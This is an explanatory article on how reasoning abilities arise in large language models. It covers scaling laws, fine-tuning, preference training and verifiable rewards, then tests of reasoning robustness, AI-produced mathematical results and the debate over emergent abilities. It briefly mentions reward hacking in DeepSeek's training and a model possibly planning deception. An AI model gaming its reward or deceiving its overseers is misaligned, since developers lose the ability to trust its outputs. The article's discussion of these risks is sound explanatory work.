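# How reasoning abilities emerge in large language models, and what this means for alignment

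## How language models are trained and tested

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Models built this way can now solve problems in mathematics, programming and science that require reasoning, which here means reaching an answer through intermediate results that depend on one another, rather than recalling it. This ability arises somewhere in training, without anyone programming the steps. The same training also shapes the model's alignment, which is the match between how it behaves and what the people it serves intend.

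### Prediction, loss and compute

A model handles text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a collection of web pages for training, in which about 16 billion words became about 23 billion tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257. The model uses the text so far to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To generate text, software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

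The network's parameters are the adjustable numbers it uses to turn the input into probabilities. They start out random. Pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, produces a base model. In this stage, the model predicts each token of real text in turn, and an optimization procedure slightly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Nobody has to label the data, because the right answer is already in the text.

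The measure of success is the pretraining loss, the model's average surprise at the next token of text it has not seen:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

A token that the model gave a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the sum, and a token that it gave a probability of one in a hundred adds 4.6. A lower loss means better predictions. Some researchers instead report perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 2 corresponds to a perplexity of 7.4, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

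Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that the whole run takes, in FLOPs (floating-point operations). A common approximation is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The six comes from two operations per parameter to make a prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter afterwards. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10²³ for the same model. A machine performing a million billion operations per second would need ten years for it.

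Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that the loss falls smoothly as a power of model size, data or compute, a relation called a scaling law. With enough data, doubling the parameters lowered the loss by about 5 percent. When compute was allocated optimally, the exponent was about 0.05, so ten times the compute lowered the loss by about 11 percent.

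Their advice on how to spend the compute did not last. They recommended putting most of any increase into larger models. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and found that size and data should grow in equal proportion. They traced part of the disagreement to a training schedule that Kaplan and colleagues had held fixed, which made shorter runs look worse than they needed to be. Their own formula has three terms:

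$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is a floor that no amount of training removes, because text is never fully predictable. The other terms are the cost of having too few parameters and too little data. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, give fitted values for the five constants, which turn the formula into

$$L(N,D) \approx 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

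Hoffmann and colleagues tested their result by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This used the same compute as the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Their formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, a difference of less than three percent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent, more than seven points above Gopher, a gap that the formula does not predict.

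The main limit of scaling laws for studying reasoning is that the loss is an average over every token of every kind of text, and only a small share of those tokens depend on getting a calculation right. The average can fall smoothly whether a given skill appears early or late, gradually or suddenly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, treats even the scaling law for loss as a local fit to experiments, not a universal theorem, because different regimes have different slopes.

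### From base model to assistant

A base model continues text, which is often not what a user wants. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) gives the example of a base model that is asked for the capital of France and outputs a question about the capital of Germany, because quiz questions on the web tend to come in lists. The model contains the information but has not been trained to answer questions.

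In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect instructions paired with good responses, written by people or by a stronger model, and train the model to give the tokens in those responses higher probability. The model is still learning to imitate text, but the text is chosen to show good responses. Verma describes a model trained on thousands of examples in which an expert searched the web, found the results thin and searched again with a better query. Given a real question, the model wrote a tidy query, ran one search, got mediocre results and answered anyway. It had learned to imitate how the expert searched, but not when to search again. One practitioner's experience is weak evidence by itself, but the cause is general. Fine-tuning rewards resemblance to the examples, token by token, whether or not the final answer is good.

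Developers next train the model on human preferences. People compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. Another method, direct preference optimization, uses less computation and adjusts the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. This stage is the one aimed most directly at alignment, because developers use it to make answers more helpful, curb hateful or invented content and improve how well the model follows instructions.

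The weakness of training on preference rewards is that the reward model only approximates what people want. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model, reports that the last stage of training ran for 1,700 steps and used preference rewards only in the final 400. DeepSeek limited their use because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward in a way its designers did not intend.

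When a question has a checkable answer, a program can replace the reward model. An answer that passes the program's check earns a fixed reward, and any other answer earns zero. *Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for training open models, named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Researchers had already used it for mathematics, and *Tulu 3* extended it to other tasks, such as following instructions when a program can check that they were followed.

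### Eight attempts at a sum

Lambert's lecture on these methods, *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, uses a question that suits a toy round of training: what is the sum of all prime numbers below 20? The answer is 77.

The model writes eight attempts, each with working and a final number. The attempts differ because software samples the tokens at random. Suppose two attempts end in 77, the correct answer. Another counts 1 as a prime and ends in 78, one omits 2 and ends in 75, and the remaining four go wrong in other ways. A program extracts the final number from each attempt and assigns a reward of 1 to the two correct attempts and 0 to the other six.

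To turn these rewards into changes, many developers use a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced under the name group relative policy optimization. It compares each attempt with the others on the same question, by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by its standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt receives +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the correct attempts and lowers that of the tokens in the wrong ones, in proportion to these numbers, with a cap on how far a single step can go. The model then answers 77 a little more often. If six of the eight attempts had been right, each correct one would have received only +0.58, so a correct attempt has more effect on a question the model usually gets wrong.

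The program compares only final numbers, so every token in a correct attempt gets the same credit, even those in a muddled step that did no harm. If all eight attempts fail, none scores above the average and the model learns nothing from that round. For this reason, the reward in Verma's first run stayed at zero for 156 steps. Lambert notes that developers often select questions that the model already solves between 20 and 80 percent of the time. For this kind of reinforcement learning to start working, the model must already be able to solve some of the questions, and that ability has to come from earlier training.

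Real training runs repeat the round on a large scale. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was an experimental model that went from pretraining to reinforcement learning with no fine-tuning in between. To train it, DeepSeek sampled 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. The order of the stages also varies in practice. DeepSeek-R1 went through fine-tuning on thousands of examples, reinforcement learning, more fine-tuning, and a last round of reinforcement learning that mixed checked answers with preference rewards.

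### Chains of thought and test scores

A chain of thought is the working a model writes before its final answer. Models can write one without any reward training. In 2022 researchers found that a prompt with worked examples, or just the words "Let's think step by step", led existing models to write out intermediate steps and made them substantially better at complex problems. Anand, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* that the model is still predicting one token after another. But each step it writes becomes part of the input for the next one. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, defines a reasoning model as one that outputs a chain of thought before its answer, and warns against taking the name to mean that it reasons as people do.

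Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems. AIME is a mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. SWE-bench tasks require changes to code that fix faults in real software. When a question has a single right answer, the usual rule is exact match, in which a program extracts the final answer and compares it with the reference. Close answers get no credit, so for the sum of primes, 78 and 12 both score zero. The check takes little computation and works for training as well as testing. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes nanochat, a small open project that trains a model on GSM8K with this comparison as its reward.

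Because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, a score also depends on how many attempts count. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If $n$ attempts at a problem include $c$ correct ones, the estimate for that problem is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

Two of the eight attempts above are correct, which gives a pass@1 of 25 percent and a pass@4 of 79 percent. The same model looks weak on this question if the tester measures how reliably it answers correctly, but strong if the tester measures whether it can answer correctly at all.

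Contamination can also make test results misleading. Pretraining data includes so much of the public web that it may contain the test questions, and a model can then recall an answer that it appears to have worked out. Van Duijn and colleagues note that some benchmark makers keep part of their questions private to guard against this.

### From GPT-3 to the models of late 2026

The methods came into use over about six years:

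- 2020: OpenAI presented GPT-3, which could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters.
- 2022: Chain-of-thought prompting showed that the same model could do much better when it wrote out its steps.
- September 2024: OpenAI released o1, the model that made the idea of a reasoning model popular.
- January 2025: DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 and described how it had used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to train it.
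- July 2026: OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 family, whose models each came with five or six settings for reasoning effort. By then, Raschka wrote, reasoning models had become a standard part of new releases.
- December 2026: The strongest public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4.

Lambert lists it as an open question whether reinforcement learning discovers new capabilities or elicits those learned in pretraining. The large gains in reasoning came after o1, which might suggest that the ability comes from reinforcement learning, but the toy round can only strengthen attempts that the model already produces. Anand and colleagues doubt that reasoning is a single ability. They describe a family of behaviours that depend on scale, task, supervision and the method of testing.

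Whether reasoning comes mostly from pretraining or from later training matters for alignment, because a model can do well by the standards of each stage without doing what its user meant. Pretraining favours likely text, fine-tuning favours resemblance to examples, preference training favours what a rater or reward model scores highly, and training with verifiable rewards favours whatever passes the check. If reasoning comes mostly from pretraining, developers may be able to bring it out with light training that changes little else. If it takes millions of rewarded attempts, they also have to ask what else the model learned from those attempts.

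## Reasoning, recall and pattern matching

A model may answer a question correctly without reasoning. It may have recalled the answer from its training data, or it may have matched the question to a familiar template and used the same method, whether or not that method applies.

Many of the dependent steps that make up reasoning can happen unseen inside the network, so researchers look for their effects on behaviour. A model that reasons about some kind of problem should solve new instances of it, change its answer when a relevant condition changes, and keep its answer when only the wording changes. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) defines logical reasoning as a person or machine using logical steps to reach a new goal. The goal must be new because otherwise nobody could tell reasoning from memorisation.

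### A proof, a sum and a puzzle

Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes by taking any finite list of them, multiplying them together and adding one. The result must have a prime factor that is not on the list. A model that writes out this proof may be reciting it, since many textbooks contain it, and the text would look the same if the model had reasoned it out. A tester learns more by asking which new primes the proof gives for the list 3, 7 and 11, because memorizing the proof is not enough to answer that. Their product plus one is 232, or 8 × 29, so the new primes are 2 and 29.

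A model that reliably adds two random twenty-digit numbers has to calculate the sums, because it could recall almost none of them from training. There are about 8 × 10³⁹ such pairs, while Chinchilla trained on 1.4 × 10¹² tokens. Each column of the sum also depends on the carry from the one before. Children learn this method at school as a template, but applying it still counts as reasoning, and matching a problem to a template is a fault only when the template does not fit.

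Changing one condition of a familiar puzzle tests for that fault. In the old riddle, a farmer must ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that has room for only one of them at a time. He cannot leave the wolf alone with the goat, or the goat alone with the cabbage. The shortest solution takes seven crossings. If the boat has room for all three, one crossing is enough, and a model that still answers seven has relied on the puzzle's resemblance to the original. The same model might solve other puzzles properly, so one failure is weak evidence about its general abilities.

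### The argument from irrelevant changes

Sceptics draw a general conclusion from failures of this kind:

1. A system that really reasons is unaffected by changes that leave the logic of a question as it was.
2. Such changes do affect language models.
3. Therefore language models do not really reason.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, tested the second premise on models from 2024. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K into templates in which the names and numbers could be changed, and generated 50 versions of each, which gave them 50 test sets that required the same steps. They ran 25 models on these sets, with eight worked examples in each prompt.

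Scores varied from set to set. For Gemma2-9B, a small open model from Google, the best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart. Its average was 79.1 percent, compared with 87 percent on the original questions, which would be consistent with contamination of its training data. GPT-4o's score fell only from 95 to 94.9 percent. These drops are weak evidence, because Mirzadeh and colleagues concede in an appendix that they are not statistically significant under a test that other researchers consider more suitable.

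A second experiment, which added a clause that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer, had much larger effects. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of them are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. On a whole set of such questions, the extra clause lowered GPT-4o's score from 94.9 to 63.1 percent and o1-preview's from 92.7 to 77.4 percent. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, fell from 80.7 to 18 percent.

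The second premise was therefore true of these models, but the first is too strong. People make more mistakes in a sum when someone is talking to them, but this doesn't show that they cannot add. It is also not always obvious which changes are irrelevant. Another question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins if the buyer plans to donate some of each. The intended answer ignores the donation, but a reader who assumes it is there for a reason might subtract the donated items, as o1-preview did. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) borrow a distinction from cognitive science between first working out what the problem is and then drawing conclusions from it. An added clause can cause a mistake in the first step without affecting the ability to do the second.

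A weaker argument still holds. If accuracy falls by 15 or 60 points when nothing relevant has changed, the model was relying partly on resemblance. How much it does so can vary by model and kind of question.

### Apple's puzzles and the reply

In June 2025, a group at Apple that included some of the same researchers moved from word problems to puzzles whose size they could control. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves. The researchers compared models with and without long chains of thought, such as DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, on 25 samples per puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens for each answer. A simulator checked every move.

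On small puzzles, the models without long reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, this collapse began at seven or eight disks. Near that point, the reasoning models also started to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt did not help.

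Within days, Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, attributed the models' failures to the design of the test. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents share a boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. Apple's versions with six or more pairs and a boat for three have no solution, but models still scored zero for not solving them. In the Tower of Hanoi, each move takes about ten tokens, so a list of moves fits within 64,000 tokens for 12 disks but not for 13, and models sometimes cut the list short and wrote that it was getting too long. When Lawsen asked for a program that solves 15 disks instead, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

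A very low, constant error rate per token can also look like a sudden collapse in accuracy as the number of disks grows. If each token is right with probability $p$, a solution of $T$ tokens is entirely right with probability $p^T$. At 99.9 percent per token, the chance of a perfect solution is about 53 percent for six disks, 8 percent for eight and less than 1 percent for nine.

The reply was right about the river crossings, and Shojaee and colleagues reduced them to solvable sizes in a revised version. Their argument was stronger on the Tower of Hanoi. With eight disks, the first wrong move came around move 40 of 255, long before any limit on output length. A constant error rate also doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. Lawsen's program is also weak evidence of reasoning, because the solution is a standard programming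 exercise that a model can recall, like Euclid's proof.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran both puzzles on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves at a time to avoid long answers, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. In the river crossings, the number of moves was a poor guide to difficulty for this model. It reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but struggled with five pairs and a boat for three. The large puzzle is easy because one repeated pattern solves it in 197 crossings: two pairs cross, then one pair brings the boat back. The small puzzle has no such pattern and few valid solutions.

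### Robustness tests in 2026

Jiang and Zhai tested rewording directly. Their prompts describe a line of people in shuffled statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob", and ask about the order of the two people at the ends. Each question has a twin in which some statements run the other way ("Bob is behind Amy"). On lines of 1,024 people, GPT-4.1, answering without a chain of thought, got 77.5 percent of the original questions right, but got both twins right in only 56.8 percent of pairs. They then varied how much GPT-5.4 reasoned before it answered:

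| Reasoning effort | 4 to 1,024 people: original | Reworded | 2,048 people: original | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 82.6% | 67.0% | 67.5% |
| Low | 97.7% | 96.9% | 64.5% | 53.0% |
| Medium | 99.4% | 98.8% | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| High | 99.9% | 99.4% | 94.0% | 65.0% |

The sceptic's second premise is almost false for this model at medium or high effort with up to 1,024 people. With 2,048 people, rewording lowered the score by 29 points at high effort, on a question where guessing scores 50 percent. Jiang and Zhai warn that the longest prompts also presented the statements differently, so length may not be the only cause. Their questions also allow a shortcut, because the person at either end of the chain appears in only one statement, which is enough to give the answer. The test therefore measures robustness to wording better than the ability to follow a long chain.

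*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) tested 16 open-weight (publicly downloadable) models on chains of up to 128 rules of the form "if X then Y", with random strings as names. Most models scored at or near 100 percent on the longest chains, and the worst scored 70 percent. In a second test, an added premise contradicted a middle step of a five-step chain, and only "Indeterminate" counted as correct. The seven models tuned to give short, direct answers scored zero or almost zero, while the nine reasoning models scored between 7.5 and 72.5 percent.

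Both results need discounting. The right answer to every long chain was "True", so a model that always answered "True", as Gemma 3 27B did, would score 100 percent on the chains and zero on the contradictions. Islam and colleagues point out that counting "Indeterminate" as the right answer to a contradiction is only a convention of their test, since in classical logic contradictory premises imply every statement, and the prompt did not tell models how to handle a conflict. The partial success of the reasoning models is more informative, because they had to notice the contradiction or at least give an answer other than the usual one.

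*How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on chains. The test listed random equalities among up to 144 variables and asked whether two of the variables were equal. With its reasoning mode off, DeepSeek-V3.2 was wrong in about 4 percent of cases when a single statement linked the two, 58 percent when the link took two statements and 85 percent when it took three. Guessing would be wrong only about half the time, so the model must usually have looked for a direct statement and answered "no" when it found none, instead of reasoning through the chain.

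The same model's error rate peaked at about 1 percent with its reasoning mode on. DeepSeek-R1, an older reasoning model, was wrong in 0.04 percent of cases with three links and 0.78 percent with seven. If each link added the same risk, the rate at seven links would be about 0.09 percent. The error rate therefore grew faster than the length of the chain, and with 200 variables it passed 10 percent on the hardest sets.

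Models that write out their reasoning can now handle chains of a few links. They still fail when premises conflict or when very long inputs use mixed wording, and at least in 2025 they failed at exact procedures that run to hundreds of moves. These limits may already have shifted, since GPT-5.4, one of the models tested, is older than GPT-6.2 Astra, and most of the other models tested are small.

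### Mathematics that nobody could have memorised

All these tests use problems with known methods, so a sceptic can always suspect that the model is following a learned template. Open problems in mathematics are different because no training document contains the answer. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of $n$ given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes time proportional to $n^2$. After decades without finding a method with a lower exponent, computer scientists adopted the hypothesis that none exists, and used it to argue that many other problems are hard too.

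*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with an algorithm that takes time proportional to $n^{1.9992}$. For a million numbers, the smaller exponent saves about 1 percent before overheads, so the result matters only for theory. Anthropic's Claude discovered the algorithm. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened it, and Claude verified the main results in Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from what came before.

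Most of the techniques were already known. Earlier work had shown how to turn 3SUM into the task of computing selected entries in the product of two long, thin matrices. A method from 1982 computes all the entries of such a product. The new idea was to go through that method, drop the operations that only contribute to unwanted entries, and prove that few operations remain. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried the same approach with other matrix identities and failed. Claude could recall the 1982 method, but not that it would work here.

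Other results show the same mixture. On October 6, OpenAI published an unreleased model's full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised a favourite trick of his in two of the solutions, to problems that "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions deeply creative. The trick came from the literature, and the model found that it applied to these two problems.

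By December there were too many results to treat as exceptions. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. The solved problems include the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with internal Claude models.

Search without much reasoning could explain the counterexamples among these results, but they are a minority. A single counterexample refutes a conjecture, and a system might find one by trying candidates until a check succeeds. The counterexample that refuted the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026 is a short list of polynomials that, according to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*, any mathematician can verify by hand. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, djbinder found that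 counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, against a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 78 among OpenAI's 372, or 21 percent. Most of the rest are general proofs, in which later steps depend on earlier ones, as the definition of reasoning requires.

The same release also shows how uneven the ability is. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, and the model made no reported progress on nine out of ten.

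### What "reasoning" can fairly mean

The new proofs show that language models do more than recall or match patterns, while the robustness tests show that they don't reason reliably about everything. These findings are compatible because reasoning, defined by behaviour, is an ability a model has on a particular kind of problem under particular conditions. DeepSeek-V3.2 can work out equalities among 144 variables with its reasoning mode on, but cannot reliably combine two equalities with it off. The question of whether the model reasons therefore has no useful answer unless it specifies the mode and the task.

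Some sceptics require more than behaviour before they call something reasoning. Both Apple papers mention the Chinese room, a thought experiment about a person who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding the language. On the behavioural definition, that person reasons if the rules lead through dependent steps to correct answers on new questions. Whether anyone in the room understands Chinese is a separate question, and the answer doesn't affect when an ability appears, which training strengthens it or what a model might do with it. A developer who worries that a model could plan a deception has the same reason to worry either way. The behavioural definition is insufficient only when people use a model's written steps as evidence of its motives, because they then need to know whether those steps produced the answer.

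## Emergence: sudden ability or sudden score

In 2022, researchers reported that language models fail almost completely at arithmetic and dozens of other tasks until they reach a certain size, and then succeed. They called these abilities emergent. If reasoning appears in this way, developers can learn little from small models about what the next large one will do. Critics replied that the abilities grow gradually and only the scores jump. As of October 2026, the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* still presented the suddenness as contested. The dispute is hard to settle partly because the two sides use "emergent" to mean several things.

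### What "emergent" can mean

Jason Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. This definition, from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, is the most widely used. To apply it, they looked for tasks on which a family of models scores about as well as random guessing up to some size, and well above that at larger sizes. They measured size by number of parameters and by training compute.

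Wei and colleagues inferred from their definition that such abilities cannot be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo built on this inference in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, using a stricter definition. They required an emergent ability to be sharp, meaning that it goes almost at once from absent to present, and unpredictable, meaning that nobody could foresee the model size at which this happens. An ability that grew steadily from nothing over a hundredfold increase in model size could satisfy Wei's definition but not this one.

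Physicists use "emergence" differently, and *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) argues that AI researchers should follow them. A fluid consists of molecules, each with its own position and momentum, but engineers can predict how it flows from a few bulk quantities such as mass and pressure. The fluid's behaviour is emergent because this much shorter description works without tracking the molecules. In a language model, the equivalent would be a compact internal mechanism that explains an ability without referring to individual parameters.

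On this view, a jump in the score is neither necessary nor sufficient. Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions, some of which should hold:

- adding more parts produces a new internal organisation;
- the system changes rapidly at a critical point, as water does when it freezes;
- it works with compressed representations of its data;
- it finds new basic elements in which to encode regularities;
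- what it learns on one task carries over to different ones.

They set a high bar for language models because training adjusts every parameter individually to fit a huge amount of human text. A computer program may become useful only when its last loop is added, but that sudden improvement does not make it emergent.

The fourth definition keeps the form of Wei's but replaces model size with pretraining loss. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) defines an ability as emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. A small model trained on a lot of text can reach the same loss as a large model trained on less, so this definition also applies to a single model as its training proceeds.

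The same case can meet one of these definitions but not another. OthelloGPT is a small network trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, yet researchers found a representation of the board inside it. This may be emergence in the physicist's sense, but it does not meet Wei's definition, because nobody compared small models with large ones. Krakauer and colleagues consider even emergence in the physicist's sense unproven here. Another team described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics", and there was only weak evidence that the network used it to predict moves.

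*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition was 1 percent with 6 billion parameters, 8 percent with 13 billion and 80 percent with 175 billion. That jump meets Wei's definition of emergence, but the scores cannot show whether the largest model contains a compact mechanism for adding. Wei catalogued 137 emergent abilities, and Berti and colleagues note that researchers have not tested most of them for such a mechanism.

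### The original evidence

Wei and colleagues gathered results from several model families, including OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. The table gives some of the thresholds they reported.

| Ability | Family | Parameters | Training compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefiting from written working in eight-digit addition, after fine-tuning | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
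| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Benefiting from a chain of thought on word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Beating chance on MMLU, averaged over 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Beating chance on TruthfulQA, a test built around common falsehoods | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
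| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The last row shows how such a threshold can mislead experts. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on that test, and OpenAI's researchers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. PaLM later succeeded with eight times the compute, without the architectural change they had proposed.

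Two of Wei's co-authors sorted all 210 tasks in BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of tests, by the shape of their scaling curves. They labelled 67 tasks as emergent and 58 as smoothly improving. No model beat chance on another 45, and the remaining 40 fitted none of these groups. They had to judge what counted as "near-random". They labelled a task about the periodic table as smoothly improving, though Schaeffer and colleagues reproduce its curve as a published example of emergence.

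In this sample, tasks with labels such as logical reasoning and causal reasoning were not especially likely to be emergent, and the share of emergent tasks was relatively low for arithmetic and mathematics. The 45 tasks on which every model failed included multi-step arithmetic and mathematical induction. Four years later, language models were proving open conjectures, so the lack of improvement with scale on those tasks did not indicate a permanent limit.

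The thresholds depend on more than size. PaLM's 62-billion-parameter version beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where the largest versions of GPT-3 and LaMDA did not, although both had more than twice as many parameters and were trained with more compute. Wei and colleagues suggest this was because PaLM had better data, with more code and more languages, and an encoding that split numbers into digits. The terms "smaller" and "larger" are therefore clear only when comparing models from the same family.

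Each model family also comes in only a few sizes. GPT-3 had eight, with none between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, and PaLM had three. When a score rises across such a gap, a chart can't show whether it rose steadily or jumped at a single point.

### How a smooth improvement becomes a jump

The measurement objection is about the scoring rule, and its arithmetic is the same as for the apparent collapse on the Tower of Hanoi. If a model gets each token right independently with probability $p$, it earns exact-match credit for a 10-token answer with probability $p^{10}$.

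| Chance that each token is right | Chance that the whole answer is right | Expected number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

When $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the model makes three fewer mistakes per answer, but its score rises by only 11 points. From 0.8 to 0.99, it makes two fewer mistakes, and the score rises by 79 points. The model improves throughout, but its exact-match score stays near zero and then rises sharply.

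Schaeffer and colleagues connect this to scaling laws. They assume for illustration that the loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters $N$, with constants $c > 0$ and $\alpha < 0$. For an answer of $L$ tokens, this gives

$$p(N) = \exp\left(-(N/c)^{\alpha}\right), \qquad \text{accuracy}(N) \approx p(N)^{L}$$

The expected number of wrong tokens is about $L(1 - p(N))$, which falls smoothly. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* acknowledges that real errors are not independent, but the curves it derives by assuming independence look much like the published ones.

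Multiple-choice tests need a separate argument because the answer is a single letter. The usual rule gives full credit if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option, and none otherwise. On a question with two options, the model's score stays at zero as the probability it assigns to the correct one rises from 0.1 to 0.49, then jumps to full credit at 0.51.

Small tests make both effects worse. A model that gets 0.1 percent of answers right has about a 90 percent chance of scoring zero on 100 questions, which looks the same on a chart as having no ability.

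Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on four models from the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under exact match, scores on the longer answers showed the familiar jump. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens to change, add or delete to correct the answer, and the improvement looked smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match.

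The researchers could also produce emergence by changing the scoring. Small networks that read handwritten digits improve smoothly with size if each image counts separately. When the researchers gave credit only for getting every image right in a set of up to ten, the same kind of network showed a sudden new ability.

### How much the objection covers

More than 92 percent of the hand-labelled emergent abilities in BIG-Bench appeared under either exact match or the all-or-nothing multiple-choice rule. This is the share of cases to which the objection could apply. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's answers on two arithmetic tasks and LaMDA's on four multiple-choice tasks, so they did not show that all of those jumps disappear. To interpret the figure, we also need to know what share of all BIG-Bench tasks are scored by these two rules. If most are, then most emergent abilities will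 appear under them whatever the cause.

Schaeffer made a stronger claim in public than the paper does, telling Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper explicitly leaves open whether language models can have emergent abilities, and concludes only that some of the reported ones appear to be mirages.

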